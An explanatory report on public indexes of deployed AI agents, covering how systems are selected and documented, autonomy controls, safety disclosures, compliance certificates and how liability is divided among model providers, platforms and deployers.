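# Measuring accountability and autonomy controls in deployed AI agents

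## What is an AI agent index, and why was one made?

An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal over several steps by choosing and using software tools, with limited human involvement. An AI agent index is a public database that describes such systems under a fixed set of headings: who built the agent, which model it runs on, what it can do without asking, how a person can stop it, and what its developer has published about its safety. Casper, Bailey and colleagues (2025) presented the first one, *The AI Agent Index*, in February 2025, with entries for 67 systems. They made it because there was no structured way to document agents, although companies were already selling them and users were already letting them write code and operate web browsers. Anyone who wanted basic information, such as which organisations build agents and what guardrails they use, had to look it up separately for each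 product.

### From chatbot to agent

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) distinguishes chatbots, which interact only with their users, from agents, which interact directly with the outside world, for example with a flight-booking website. A chatbot asked about Japanese cheesecake will produce a recipe, while an agent asked to get the supplies for one will look for shops, fill a basket and pay.

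The cheesecake example comes from *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a 2023 OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues. A user who does not live in Japan asks an agent for the cheesecake supplies, and the agent goes to a flight-booking website and buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan. The user notices too late to get a refund. A chatbot with the same misunderstanding would have produced a silly paragraph about flights, which the user could have ignored.

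Both products may run on the same foundation model, the large general-purpose model (such as GPT, Claude or Gemini) that handles language. The software around the model, called scaffolding, turns it into an agent by giving it planning, memory, tools and permissions. The model proposes a step, such as a search for cream cheese. The scaffolding carries out that step through a browser or another program and returns the result, and the model then proposes the next step. The scaffolding largely determines whether the agent can reach a payment page and whether it has to check with the user before paying.

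Several parties may be involved in one purchase. Suppose one company trains a model and another, the developer, builds a shopping agent on top of it. If a supermarket chain licenses the agent, sets a spending limit and offers it to customers, the supermarket is the deployer. A single firm can fill all these roles. The terms are not settled. Shavit and colleagues use "system deployer" for whoever builds and operates the system around the model. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), the second edition of the index, uses "deployer" for a business that configures an agent on somebody else's platform. The index's usage suits commercial products better, because the platform company cannot foresee every use and the business has no way to inspect the model.

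There is no sharp border between chatbots and agents. Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, declined to draw one and named four characteristics that raise a system's degree of agency, especially in combination:

- Underspecification is the degree to which the system can reach a goal without concrete instructions on how to reach it.
- Directness of impact is the degree to which its actions affect the world with no human in between.
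- Goal-directedness is the degree to which it acts as if someone had designed or trained it to achieve a particular quantifiable objective.
- Long-term planning is the degree to which it makes decisions that depend on one another over time, or predictions over a long horizon.

Chan and colleagues use a literature review to illustrate differences in agency. A person using a search engine types the queries, picks the papers, reads them and writes up the result, while a more agentic system needs only the topic. They also distinguish agency from autonomy in the ordinary sense. They count many factory robots as autonomous because the robots run for long stretches without an operator, but not as agents because the robots act only within the factory and affect only the product they are making.

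### Accountability and control

Chan and colleagues insist that calling a system agentic does not shift moral responsibility from people to the system. Accountability means that an identifiable party must explain an agent's actions and others can make that party answer for them. The idea owes much to the political scientist Mark Bovens, whose definition *Unraveling the Nuances of AI Accountability* (2024) quotes: accountability is a relationship between an actor and a forum, in which the actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and "the actor may face consequences". The forum can be a court, but *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) also includes journalists, public agencies and the people harmed. It defines accountability by who is accountable, for what, to whom, and under which circumstances.

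It is hard to say who is accountable for the plane ticket. Shavit and colleagues point out that the company that trained the model could have made it more reliable, the company that built the agent could have blocked purchases without explicit approval, the user could have withheld purchasing authority, and the airline could have required confirmation from a human. Each can blame the others, and Cooper and colleagues trace this problem of "many hands" in computing to the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, who described it in 1996. Shavit and colleagues propose that at least one human entity, meaning a person, a company or another legal body, should be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm that an agent causes. They offer no firm view on how the law should divide the burden.

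An autonomy control lets a person limit, approve, watch or stop what an agent does. Examples for the shopping agent include a spending cap, a confirmation box before payment, and a stop button that works halfway through an order. The confirmation box might have prevented the ticket, while accountability settles who bears the cost afterwards. The two are connected because a deployer who switched the box off owes an explanation, and people can only ask for it if they know the box existed.

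*Unraveling the Nuances of AI Accountability* divides an accountability process into an information phase, a discussion phase, and the imposition of consequences. Public documentation such as an index can help with the information phase, but it cannot compel a company to answer a question or refund a ticket.

### Practice, disclosure and behaviour

If the developer of the shopping agent tests in-house how often the agent buys the wrong thing, those tests are part of the developer's practice. What the developer publishes about them is its disclosure. Whether the agent asks before it pays, on a particular website on a particular day, is the agent's behaviour. These three things are easy to confuse. A developer's disclosure can make it look more or less careful than it is, and even a developer that tests diligently and reports honestly can sell an agent that fails on a website nobody thought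 to try.

An index of public documents directly measures only disclosure, so anything it suggests about practice or behaviour is an inference. Casper and colleagues accept that some developers may have internal safety documents or procedures that the researchers never found, and Staufer and colleagues state that they did not probe agents' behaviour or run benchmarks. It therefore matters how the researchers record missing information. In the second edition, "None found" means that they found no public information, and "None" means that they confirmed that something does not exist. In the first edition, the researchers did not make this distinction and wrote "None" or "Unknown" when they had no information, so a "None" from 2024 may mean that nobody ran a test or that nobody published it.

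An empty entry still matters for accountability, whatever the reason for it. A user with a useless plane ticket cannot cite a test report that a company keeps private, and a buyer choosing between two agents cannot compare such reports. But the buyer should not conclude that the agent with the fuller entry is safer.

### Why records of models were not enough

Researchers had been proposing standard forms for AI documentation for years before anyone indexed agents. Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018), in *Datasheets for Datasets*, borrowed the idea from the electronics industry, where every component comes with a sheet describing its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. They wanted every dataset to come with a similar record of why and how its makers collected it, what it contains and what it is suitable for. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Model Cards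 for Model Reporting*, applied the idea to trained models. Their model card is one or two pages long and lists the model's makers, its intended uses and out-of-scope uses, and its performance by group, such as age, gender or skin type.

Mitchell and colleagues gave two worked examples, a detector of smiling faces and a classifier of toxic comments. The form suits such models well. A smile detector takes a photograph and reports whether the person is smiling, so a prospective user can learn a good deal about how it will perform from its error rates for different groups of people.

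An agent can have abilities that its underlying model's documentation does not describe. One example from the first AI Agent Index is Magentic-One, a Microsoft system that runs by default on GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from OpenAI. Its scaffolding consists of a component called the Orchestrator, which directs four others: WebSurfer, FileSurfer, Coder and ComputerTerminal. Together they can post on the web, execute commands on a file system, and write and run code. A reader could not learn this from a model card for GPT-4o, because products that only chat use the same model. Staufer and colleagues argue that safety-critical behaviour arises from an agent's planning, tools, memory and policies as well as from its model. They warn that regulators and buyers who rely on model documentation alone may get false assurance.

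System cards, which are developers' published reports on the tests, risks and safeguards of a system, come closer. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) credits Meta with formalising the concept, on the argument that risk lies where data, model and product meet. But one developer's card for one product does not by itself give readers comparable facts about sixty others. Databases covering many organisations, such as the Foundation Model Transparency Index, dealt with models. Iyer (2025) knew of no equivalent for agents when he reported on the new index for Tech Policy Press in *Researchers Develop an AI Agent Index to Inform Governance of Agentic Systems*.

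### The first AI Agent Index

Casper and colleagues, at MIT, Harvard, Stanford, the Hebrew University and three other institutions, looked for agents between August 2024 and January 2025. They searched the web, the academic literature, existing lists of agents and the leaderboards of benchmarks, which are standard tests of capability. They assessed whether each system showed Chan and colleagues' four characteristics to a significant degree, without trying to settle what an agent is. They excluded any system that did not have meaningfully more agency than ChatGPT-4o.

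An entry also had to describe a whole system, which excluded language models on their own and toolkits for building agents, unless the toolkit came with a qualifying flagship system. The system had to be a deployed product or open source, and able to do a diverse range of tasks. The researchers used their discretion to include systems that leading companies had announced but not yet released, such as OpenAI's o3. The cutoff was 31 December 2024, which excluded OpenAI's Operator, a browser agent. Different versions of one named system shared a single entry.

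The researchers filled in an "agent card" for each of the 67 systems, with 33 fields of information in six groups: basic information, the developer, the system's components, guardrails and oversight, evaluations, and the wider ecosystem (what the agent connects to and how people use it). They sent each draft card to the developer and asked for corrections, but only 36% responded. The finished database has over 2,200 entries, each based on public sources or this correspondence.

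The card for Magentic-One, for example, lists precautions that the developers recommend under controls and guardrails, such as running the system in an isolated environment and having a human oversee it, but whoever installs the system has to implement them. The field for monitoring and shutdown procedures records only that logs are kept while the system runs, and includes no shutdown procedure. Under safety evaluations, the researchers quote Microsoft's statement that its tests came out as expected, but they did not repeat the tests. The card also has a minor error in dating the announcement to November 2023, since the default model's version name includes a date in May 2024.

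Across the whole index, 45 of the 67 systems came from developers in the United States. Companies had built 49 and academic groups 18. Fifty specialised in software engineering or in operating a computer, and about half had first reached users in the second half of 2024. What Casper and colleagues could find out about a system depended heavily on the subject:

| Publicly available item | Systems (of 67) | Share |
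|---|---|---|
| Documentation | 47 | 70.1% |
| Code | 33 | 49.3% |
| Safety policy | 13 | 19.4% |
| External safety evaluation | 6 | 9.0% |
| Internal safety evaluation | 5 | 7.5% |

The overall figure for code release makes the companies look more open than they are. Sixteen of the 18 academic projects released their code, compared with 17 of the 49 company systems, or about a third. Including academic projects may lower the safety figures, since a university group that shares a prototype is unlikely to hire outside testers, but the effect is small. Even if all six external evaluations were of company products, they would cover only 12% of those products. Casper and colleagues add that most of the systems with formal, publicly reported safety testing came from a small number of large companies, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

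These are counts of systems, so a developer with several systems is counted several times (Google DeepMind has three). Iyer's report treats the 13 systems with a safety policy as 13 developers, which the data do not support. The researchers found no public account of internal safety testing for 62 systems, but this does not show that those systems went untested. The search covered only English-language sources, and nearly two thirds of developers did not respond.

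Even on that reading, the contrast in the table is hard to explain away. Developers need to publish documentation if they want people to use a product, but they seem to have faced no comparable pressure to publish safety results. Casper and colleagues concluded that policymakers should start with mechanisms for disclosure, and suggested paid schemes for reporting flaws, coordinated testing of agents, and a regulator or standards body to maintain indexes like theirs. They gave no scores, partly because they foresaw that developers might "game" an index by publishing perfunctory material to fill the fields.

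The 2025 edition has since replaced the earlier one. It describes 30 systems as of 31 December 2025, in greater depth and under substantially revised criteria. According to the index's *Further Details* page, only nine fields carried over unchanged, so a change in a count between editions does not necessarily mean that developers changed what they do.

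## How are agents chosen and described?

Staufer and colleagues drew up the first list of candidates for the 2025 edition by putting loosely worded questions to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They used each chatbot's research mode, which searches the web at length before answering. In one prompt, they asked for the most significant agents then available that were "actually agentic, not just AI chatbots". In another, they supplied the list so far and asked which important agents were missing. The searches produced 95 candidates, including ChatGPT, Harvey (an assistant for lawyers) and SWE-agent (an academic coding project).

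A search like this favours products that get a lot of attention, and one prompt included an instruction to focus on those "talked about a lot". The researchers also compared the list with the first edition, with Princeton's Holistic Agent Leaderboard (which collects benchmark results for agents) and with AIAgentsList.com, a directory of more than 600 products. They consulted two experts on the Chinese market in case they had missed anything because of language or unfamiliarity. They then screened the candidates, researching doubtful cases in depth before deciding.

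Thirty systems remained. The paper lists the candidates with the chosen systems in bold but does not give a reason for each rejection, so readers cannot reconstruct every decision. Gemini CLI, a Google agent that runs in a command window, is one of the thirty but does not appear among the candidates under that name.

### The selection rule

To be included, a system had to meet all four agency criteria, at least one of the three impact criteria, and all three practicality criteria, as of 31 December 2025.

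| Group | Criterion | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Agency (all four) | Autonomy | At least level L2, at which user and agent plan and carry out the work together |
| | Goal complexity | Reliably making at least three tool calls on its own, from a high-level task without step-by-step instructions |
| | Environmental interaction | Write access to a computer and the ability to choose tools |
| | Generality | Handling underspecified instructions and adapting to new, related tasks |
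| Impact (at least one) | Public interest | At least 10,000 searches or, for open-source projects, at least 20,000 GitHub stars in total |
| | Market significance | A developer with a market capitalisation or valuation of at least US$1 billion |
| | Developer significance | A developer that the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index covers, that belongs to the Frontier Model Forum (an industry body), or that signed one of two sets of safety commitments |
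| Practicality (all three) | Public availability | A product that the public can use, as opposed to an internal system or limited pre-release |
| | Deployability | Working off the shelf with minimal configuration and no software engineering expertise |
| | General purpose | Performing general-purpose tasks in practice, however the developer advertises it |

A tool call is one use of a tool, such as opening a web page or running a command. The shopping agent in the cheesecake example would meet the requirement of three tool calls, since it has to search, fill a basket and pay. But it would fail the general-purpose criterion because it only shops.

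The agency criteria draw partly on four characteristics from Chan and colleagues, which the first edition's researchers applied by judgement. The 2025 version adds two thresholds that are more definite, the three tool calls and the level of autonomy. The levels come from a scale by Feng, McDonald and Zhang, which runs from L1, where the user directs the agent, to L5, where the user can only watch. A product must reach at least L2 at its most autonomous, so several chat products qualified for the Index even though they also have an ordinary conversational mode at L1. The method cannot fully support the word "reliably", because the researchers ran no tests and judged from documents, demonstrations and their own look at the products.

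For the public-interest criterion, Staufer and colleagues used Ahrefs, a search-data provider, to estimate Google searches for each product's five most popular search terms. They asked OpenAI's GPT-5.2 model to propose the terms and avoid ambiguous ones, since someone searching for "comet" may mean the astronomical object. The criterion does not specify a period for the 10,000 searches, although the field list describes monthly estimates. The measure works badly for agents inside larger products because people may not search for them by name. Enterprise agents also usually attract fewer searches than consumer agents.

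Such agents can still qualify through the size of the company that sells them. The market criterion is rather generous, because a billion-dollar company passes it with any agent, even one that nobody uses. An open-source project with 20,000 stars does not need that valuation, and neither does a company that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, from the 2024 summit in Seoul, or the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments, a Chinese counterpart from the same year. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, a press release of February 2026, mentions the valuation next to public availability and ease of use, as if every developer needed it.

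### What the rule leaves out

The rule excludes agents that companies use only internally. Staufer and colleagues describe these agents, particularly those inside frontier AI companies, as much more opaque than the products in the Index, so the rule leaves out the agents that outsiders know least about. They could hardly have included these agents, because their method relies on public documents.

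The researchers also excluded domain-specific agents, though the distinction is narrow. They excluded GitHub Copilot because it only codes, but included Claude Code because it can do general tasks by writing and running code. Cursor and Devin, two well-known coding agents, were candidates but are not among the thirty agents included, and neither is Harvey. Most systems in the first edition specialised in software engineering or computer use, so the general-purpose criterion alone makes the two editions hard to compare.

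Small developers are left out if they cannot meet any of the impact criteria. The first edition included academic projects, while all thirty systems in the second are company products. Staufer and colleagues warn that smaller or newer agents may differ in transparency or bring risks that the Index does not capture. In the first edition, most of the formal safety testing came from a few large companies, while university groups released their code far more often than companies did. If both patterns still hold, the 2025 figures probably overstate how common safety reporting is in the wider market and understate how much code is open.

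The cutoff date matters too. OpenClaw, an open-source agent that drew intense interest and concern in early 2026, has no entry.

### Three types of agent

The first AI Agent Index sorted systems by application: software, computer use, universal, research, robotics and "other". The second edition, by Staufer and colleagues, sorted them by how people use them.

Twelve systems are **chat applications with agentic tools**, in which the user types a request into a conversation and the agent uses tools to carry it out. Examples are ChatGPT Agent, Claude, Manus and Claude Code. Claude Code is included because its user also converses with it, though in a terminal (a window for typed commands).

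The five **browser-based agents** mainly operate a browser or a whole device. Perplexity's Comet, OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas and Opera Neon are browsers, while Alibaba's Mobile-Agent and ByteDance's Agent TARS run directly on phones or desktop computers. A chatbot with web search does not count, because it mostly retrieves and summarises pages. Staufer and colleagues consider browser agents riskier because they can run in the background, start in response to events, and make transactions directly.

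The 13 **enterprise workflow agents** are business platforms such as Microsoft Copilot Studio and Salesforce Agentforce. On most of them, an employee builds a workflow from steps, some of which an agent carries out. For example, an incoming email might start the workflow, and the agent might then update a customer record. On HubSpot's Breeze platform, the employee fills in the blanks of a prompt template and writes no code.

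The boundaries between the types are loose. The home page of the index that Casper and colleagues founded lists Browser Use, whose agent operates web pages, under "Enterprise". But in the paper's discussion of autonomy, Staufer and colleagues count it as one of the five browser agents. In a group of five, one system changes a percentage by 20 points, so the raw counts are more useful than the percentages.

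Deciding what counts as one system also takes judgement. The researchers combined a company's ready-made agent and its tool for building agents into one entry if the two had comparable uses, and listed them separately if they had different audiences. OpenAI therefore has five entries, Google three, and Anthropic and Perplexity two each. These four companies account for 12 of the 30 systems, and the Index covers only 22 developers, so a finding about half the agents may not apply to half the developers.

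### The 45 fields

A field is one item of information that the researchers record for every system. The appendix to the paper lists 45 of them.

| Group | Number | Fields |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion criteria | 4 | Search volume; GitHub stars; market capitalisation or valuation; important developer |
| Product overview | 8 | Name; short description; release date; advertised use; price; who uses it; website; category |
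| Company and accountability | 8 | Developer; legal entity; place of incorporation; for-profit status; parent company; governance documents; AI safety or trust framework; compliance with standards |
| Technical capabilities | 8 | Model; documentation; observation space; action space; memory; user interface; user roles; which components are open |
| Autonomy and control | 5 | Autonomy level and planning depth; user approval; execution monitoring; emergency stop; usage monitoring |
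| Ecosystem interaction | 4 | Identification to humans; technical identification; interoperability standards; web conduct |
| Safety, evaluation and impact | 8 | Guardrails; sandboxing; types of risk evaluated; internal safety evaluations; third-party testing; benchmark performance; bug bounties; known incidents |

The observation space is everything the agent can take in, and the action space is everything it can do, including which of its tools can change things. Sandboxing means running the agent in an isolated environment to limit the damage its mistakes can do. Interoperability standards include the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to tools and data sources. Web conduct mainly covers whether the agent obeys robots.txt, the file where a website's owner lists the pages automated visitors should avoid.

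The six descriptive groups contain 41 fields, and the inclusion criteria bring the total to 45. The AI Agent Index site's account of changes since 2024 confirms the count of 41. The researchers added 16 new fields, adapted 16 from older ones and kept 9. They dropped another eight. The paper's main text could give the impression that the inclusion criteria are additional to the 45.

The Index describes 30 systems in 45 fields each, which gives 1,350 entries. Most are short text, and those with any content average 14 words. Many entries could hardly be blank, since every product has a name, a developer and a category. The percentage of missing information across the whole Index is therefore lower than for the fields that matter to accountability.

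The field definitions affect what a filled field means. For example, benchmark results belong to the safety group, although many benchmarks measure only how well an agent does its job. A developer that publishes only a good score on a computer-use benchmark therefore has one of its eight safety fields filled.

### How the researchers filled in the fields

Seven of the paper's nine authors made the annotations, which are the entries with their sources. Staufer and colleagues assigned each annotator particular fields instead of particular agents. One person who reads about the stop buttons of all thirty products is more likely to apply the same standard than thirty people who each read about one. The drawback is that there may be no annotator who sees how one product's permissions, guardrails and stop controls fit together. Yawen Duan of Concordia AI led the annotation of the Chinese agents,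 which was an exception to this division. A second annotator reviewed every entry.

The annotators used only public information: documentation, company blogs, published papers, terms of service, and the "trust center" pages where companies post security certificates and reports. They could also create an account, try a demonstration and record what they saw in the interface, but they could not run experiments. For instance, they could report that a product has a stop button, but could not send the agent to a test website to see how it identified itself. They relied on documentation even for open-source agents and did not analyse the code. They had to cite sources for every field, with a time stamp for a video, and the project archived the web pages it linked to.

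The guide tells annotators to describe the agent and leave out its underlying model. For example, a test of GPT-4o alone does not count as a test of an agent that runs on GPT-4o. The guide does allow "properly contextualized" model evaluations, but it does not define the phrase.

Builder platforms needed a separate rule because customers can build agents that range from harmless to quite powerful. The annotators described the most capable agent a customer could readily configure and noted the default settings. On HubSpot's platform, for example, actions require approval by default, but a customer can create agents that start automatically and work in the background without approval. The autonomy recorded for a builder platform is therefore an upper limit, and a typical customer's agent may have much less.

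The annotators also had standard codes for fields they could not fill. They were to write "None found" only when they were confident that no public information existed, though they could still miss a document. "None" meant confirmed absence, and "Not applicable" meant that the field made no sense for the agent, as with the parent company of an independent firm. For unfinished entries, "UNSURE" meant that the information might exist somewhere, and "TODO" marked an entry to revisit.

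### A worked example: Claude Code

Staufer and colleagues print one entry in full in the paper, for Anthropic's Claude Code. They chose it because it has no gaps, so it illustrates the form well but is not typical. Claude Code was the only one of the thirty systems for which they found information in all eight safety fields.

Claude Code meets all three impact criteria, although an agent needs to meet only one. Its monthly search volume peaked at 348,625, Anthropic had a valuation of $183 billion, and the company belongs to the Frontier Model Forum and signed the Seoul commitments. The entry also lists 50,700 GitHub stars. The threshold for stars applies to open-source projects, and the entry records Claude Code as closed source, but Claude Code meets the criteria without them.

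The agency criteria are easy to match to the Claude Code entry. Claude Code covers levels L1 to L4. In planning mode it resembles a simple chatbot, but with automatic approval on, it can plan and take several steps with different tools. It can edit files and run commands, which satisfies the write access requirement.

The product meets the practicality criteria less clearly. Anthropic first released it in February 2025 and made it generally available in May, so it meets the availability requirement. But it runs in a terminal, which fits poorly with the rule that using a product should take no software engineering expertise. Anthropic also advertises it as a coding agent, so it meets the general-purpose criterion only because the researchers consider what a product can do in practice.

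One field from each descriptive group shows what the entries contain. The versions below follow the AI Agent Index's *Claude Code* page:

- Advertised use (product): coding agent.
- AI safety or trust framework (company): Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which applies to the whole company.
- Action space (technical): the file system, bash commands (typed instructions to the computer) and MCP.
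- Emergency stop (autonomy): the user can pause or stop the agent at any time.
- Web conduct (ecosystem): three Anthropic web programs, ClaudeBot, Claude-User and Claude-SearchBot, respect robots.txt and do not try to get around CAPTCHAs, according to the company. Independent reports describe very heavy crawling and some apparent disregard of site owners' wishes.
- Internal safety evaluations (safety): the system card for Opus 4.5 has a section on agentic misuse.

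The web-conduct entry includes both Anthropic's claim and the evidence against it, which Anthropic's documentation alone does not. But the three programs serve Anthropic's products in general, and the entry does not establish whether Claude Code follows the same rules when it fetches a page from a user's own computer.

The safety entry fits the rule about describing the agent even less well. Opus 4.5 is a foundation model, and Claude Code lets the user choose among Anthropic's models. The field for types of risk contains the same sentence about agentic misuse, and the third-party testing field refers to a tool-use benchmark in the same system card. A section on agentic misuse is more relevant to the agent than a test of chat answers, so the exception in the guide may cover it. But the entry doesn't give any results or show how Claude Code performed with its own tools and permission settings.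 Staufer and colleagues count Claude Code among the four products with an agent-specific system card, which seems generous on this evidence.

A full entry can include unfavourable information. The page lists an AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign under known incidents, and this counts as information just as a favourable test result would.

The page is also less clear than the paper in places. Its price field lists 20, 100 and 200 with hardly any explanation, while the paper's appendix gives the currency and names the subscription plans. The appendix is therefore the better source when the two differ.

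### Later versions

Staufer and colleagues published the paper in February 2026 and revised it in May. In February, the University of Cambridge reported that 198 of the 1,350 fields (14.7%) had no information. In the revised paper, the count is 227 (16.8%). Both versions describe the same thirty products as of the same date, so the increase most likely comes from changes in how the researchers coded the fields, not from developers becoming more secretive.

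Staufer and colleagues published the peer-reviewed version on 25 June 2026 in the proceedings of FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing. The Index's home page was still headed "Updated 2025 Edition" that month, with no sign of a 2026 edition. The researchers still accept corrections through an online form, so entries on the site may change while the snapshot date remains 31 December 2025.

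## Who answers for an agent, and under which rules?

Eight of the Index's 45 fields concern the company behind an agent, including its legal entity and the standards it claims to meet. Someone who has lost money or privacy because of an agent could use these fields to find out whom to contact, but would need other sources to find out whether the company owes them compensation.

### The company behind the product

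The legal entity matters because a claimant has to sue a company rather than a brand. For example, the person with the useless plane ticket would need to know that the company behind Claude Code is Anthropic, PBC. The place of incorporation helps a claimant work out where to sue. In the United States, a claimant can generally sue a company in the state where it is incorporated or has its principal place of business, and sometimes where the harm occurred.

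The parent company's identity is less useful, since courts usually treat a parent and its subsidiary as separate. For-profit status hardly helps. Anthropic, for example, is a public benefit corporation, so its directors have to weigh a public benefit against profit, but this does not give an injured customer a claim.

The AI Agent Index's entries for place of incorporation and parent company are not entirely consistent, even though these fields look like the easiest to fill in. The *Copilot Agents* page gives Microsoft's place of incorporation as "Redmond, Washington", but companies incorporate in a state, and Redmond is Microsoft's headquarters. The field's definition makes the two easy to confuse because it asks for both headquarters and legal domicile. The same page lists Microsoft as its own parent company, while the Claude Code entry has "Not applicable" in that field.

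For a customer, "governance documents analysis" is probably the most important of the eight fields, because a company's terms of service can specify the court, cap damages or require private arbitration. The entries for Claude Code, Copilot Agents and Glean only name or link to the documents, so customers have to analyze them themselves. The terms generally don't bind a bystander who never accepted them.

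There is also no field for a complaints address. None of the eight fields that Staufer and colleagues list for this group in their appendix covers "contact mechanisms", although they say the group does.

They report that 21 of the 30 agents come from companies incorporated in the United States and five from companies incorporated in China. The other four come from Germany (SAP and n8n), Norway (Opera) and the Cayman Islands (Manus). These are counts of agents, although one caption calls them counts of companies. Counted by developer, 13 of the 22 companies are American, five are Chinese and four are from elsewhere, which lowers the American share from 70% to 59%. Either way, a person harmed in France or Kenya would most likely have to deal with a company on another continent.

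### Safety frameworks

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it assesses and limits risks from its AI systems. Staufer and colleagues found references to one for 15 of the 30 agents and no documented framework for 10. They do not explain how they classified the remaining five.

They summarise this as half of developers publishing a framework, which again counts each agent as a separate developer. Frameworks usually apply to a whole company, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have ten entries between them. If all ten are among the 15 positive results, three companies account for two thirds of those results.

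The documents listed in this field also differ rather a lot. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework mainly concern catastrophic risks from powerful models. Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard is a general set of internal rules, and the version in the Index dates from 2022, before any of these agents existed in their present form. The AI Agent Index's *Glean Agents* page links to a Responsible AI Policy and lists four more policies on matters such as incident response, but marks them "all locked".

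A framework is mostly useful to someone who has been harmed because it is a public promise. If a company promised to test every release and skipped one, a claimant or regulator can cite that promise. But a framework about catastrophic risk is of little use to someone whose agent bought an unwanted plane ticket, because the company never promised anything about purchases.

Only one of the five Chinese agents had a documented safety framework and only one had a documented compliance standard, both from Z.ai. Two native Chinese speakers reviewed the coverage of safety frameworks, including those available only in Mandarin, so a language barrier is a weak explanation. Staufer and colleagues caution that the companies may comply with standards without publicly documenting it.

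Only five of the 30 agents had no documented compliance standard. Four of those must be Chinese, so at most one comes from elsewhere. Ten agents lack a safety framework, and this gap is much more widespread, with at least six of the ten coming from outside China.

### What the certificates attest

Most of the compliance entries refer to one or more of three standards.

SOC 2 is a report by an independent accountant on a service company's controls. It always covers security, and the company can add availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. For a Type I report, the accountant assesses whether the controls are suitably designed on a given date. For a Type II report, the accountant also assesses whether they worked over a period, often six or twelve months.

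ISO/IEC 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. A certified company has identified its security risks, chosen controls for them, and set up a process for reviewing both.

ISO/IEC 42001 similarly requires a company to have an AI policy, assigned roles, risk assessments, and assessments of how its AI systems could affect people. Salesforce announced that its Agentforce platform had been certified under the standard, which it called the first international AI management standard.

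The auditors examine how the company runs itself, and none of the three standards sets a maximum error rate for an agent. Suppose an agent has permission to read a customer database and send email, and it sends one customer's travel plans to another. The agent has a valid login, the connection is encrypted, and the system logs the message. A SOC 2 auditor could find every control working as described. Under ISO/IEC 42001, the company should have considered the risk of such a mistake, but it could have judged the risk acceptable and kept its certificate.

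The certificates still have some value. An agent with access to customer records on a badly secured server is dangerous however well it behaves, and the log the auditor checked may later show what happened. But they are evidence about the company's security and management, and only indirectly about the agent.

The field also mixes certificates with laws. Its definition includes "claimed compliance", and entries include HIPAA, the American law on health records, and GDPR, the European law on personal data. A company that lists GDPR is claiming to follow a law it is already required to follow.

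The person harmed may also be unable to read the underlying report. Salesforce hosts a copy of OpenAI's SOC 2 report, but the terms on its *SOC 2 Report* page require readers to accept confidentiality obligations on behalf of their employer and confirm that they have the authority to do so. A private person preparing a complaint can't meet these terms the way a corporate buyer checking a supplier can.

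### From the model to the customer

At least four parties usually contribute to what an agent does: the model provider, the platform company that supplies the scaffolding, the deployer, and the tool providers, which run services the agent calls, such as a payment system or a database. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), separates the platform company from the company that builds an application on the platform, and also includes the end user.

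Staufer and colleagues compare three products to show how much a company's control over its agent varies. OpenAI controls both the model and the scaffolding of ChatGPT Agent and can see the environment it works in. Perplexity's Comet is itself the browser, which gives Perplexity direct access to where the agent acts. HubSpot, which sells business software, controls how its Breeze agents coordinate their steps but may see only part of what its customers do with them. All three companies have limited control over outside tools.

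The contracts don't follow this distribution of control very closely and tend to pass responsibility down the chain. Under OpenAI's *Business terms*, the customer is "solely responsible for all use of the Outputs" and for judging whether they are accurate and appropriate for its purpose. OpenAI's Services Agreement allocates responsibility the same way.

Making the customer responsible for judging output makes sense for a chatbot, where a person reads the text and decides whether to use it. An agent's output may be an instruction to send an email, which the scaffolding carries out at once. The customer can judge that output in advance only if the agent stops and asks. A customer that turns off approvals is therefore still responsible for judging the output, but can no longer do so before each action.

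IMDA's framework also holds the organisations that deploy agents, and the people who oversee them, accountable for what the agents do. IMDA advises deployers to cover security, performance guarantees and data protection in their contracts with outside suppliers. It also advises them to ask what the agent can do and how it handles data, and to request features such as a separate identity for each agent and logs of its tool calls. If the supplier does not provide these features, IMDA suggests narrowing the agent's job, for instance by keeping it away from sensitive data.

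There is a decent case for holding the deployer responsible. It chose to use an agent, knows what the agent is for, and is often the only company in the chain that the injured person has heard of. But it may also be the party least able to prevent the mistake or bargain over its cost. A bank can demand logs and guarantees from a software supplier, while a travel agency with twelve employees will probably accept the standard terms.

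Responsibility can also become unclear within one company. IMDA describes how PwC Singapore divided it for an agent that drafts internal reports. The owner of the use case answers for whether the agent is appropriate, a technology risk team advises on controls, the development team builds and monitors the system, and the staff who use it check each draft. The Index has no field for these roles, because its entries describe the developer's product rather than the deployer's organisation.

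### HubSpot Breeze

Suppose the travel agency sets up a Breeze agent that starts when an email arrives, looks up the sender, and replies without approval. A customer named Anna Berg writes in, and the agent sends her the itinerary and passport number of another customer with the same name.

Four companies may have contributed to this. According to Staufer and colleagues, Breeze supports only OpenAI's models and selects among them automatically, so OpenAI provided the model and the agency did not choose it. HubSpot provided the platform, and the agency wrote the instructions and left out the approval step. An outside developer could have built the lookup tool, because HubSpot's *Agent tools reference (BETA)* explains how to build custom tools for its agents. *Our ecosystem vision for the agent era* confirms that HubSpot's developer terms also cover products with agentic features, including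 access through MCP.

The second Anna Berg has a contract only with the agency. If she sues HubSpot instead, the agency may still have to pay under HubSpot's customer terms. The April 2026 version requires customers to indemnify HubSpot (pay for its defence and any damages) when an outsider's claim arises from illegal use of the service, a breach of the agreement, or the customer's use of third-party products. If the lookup tool counts as a third-party product, the agency could pay for a fault in software that neither it nor HubSpot wrote. HubSpot promises to defend customers against claims that its service infringes a patent, but that promise does not cover a leaked passport number.

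The same terms allow HubSpot to suspend a customer whose use of the service is causing harm to others, so HubSpot could have stopped the agent. They also state that HubSpot has no general duty to screen or monitor customers' data and materials unless the law requires it.

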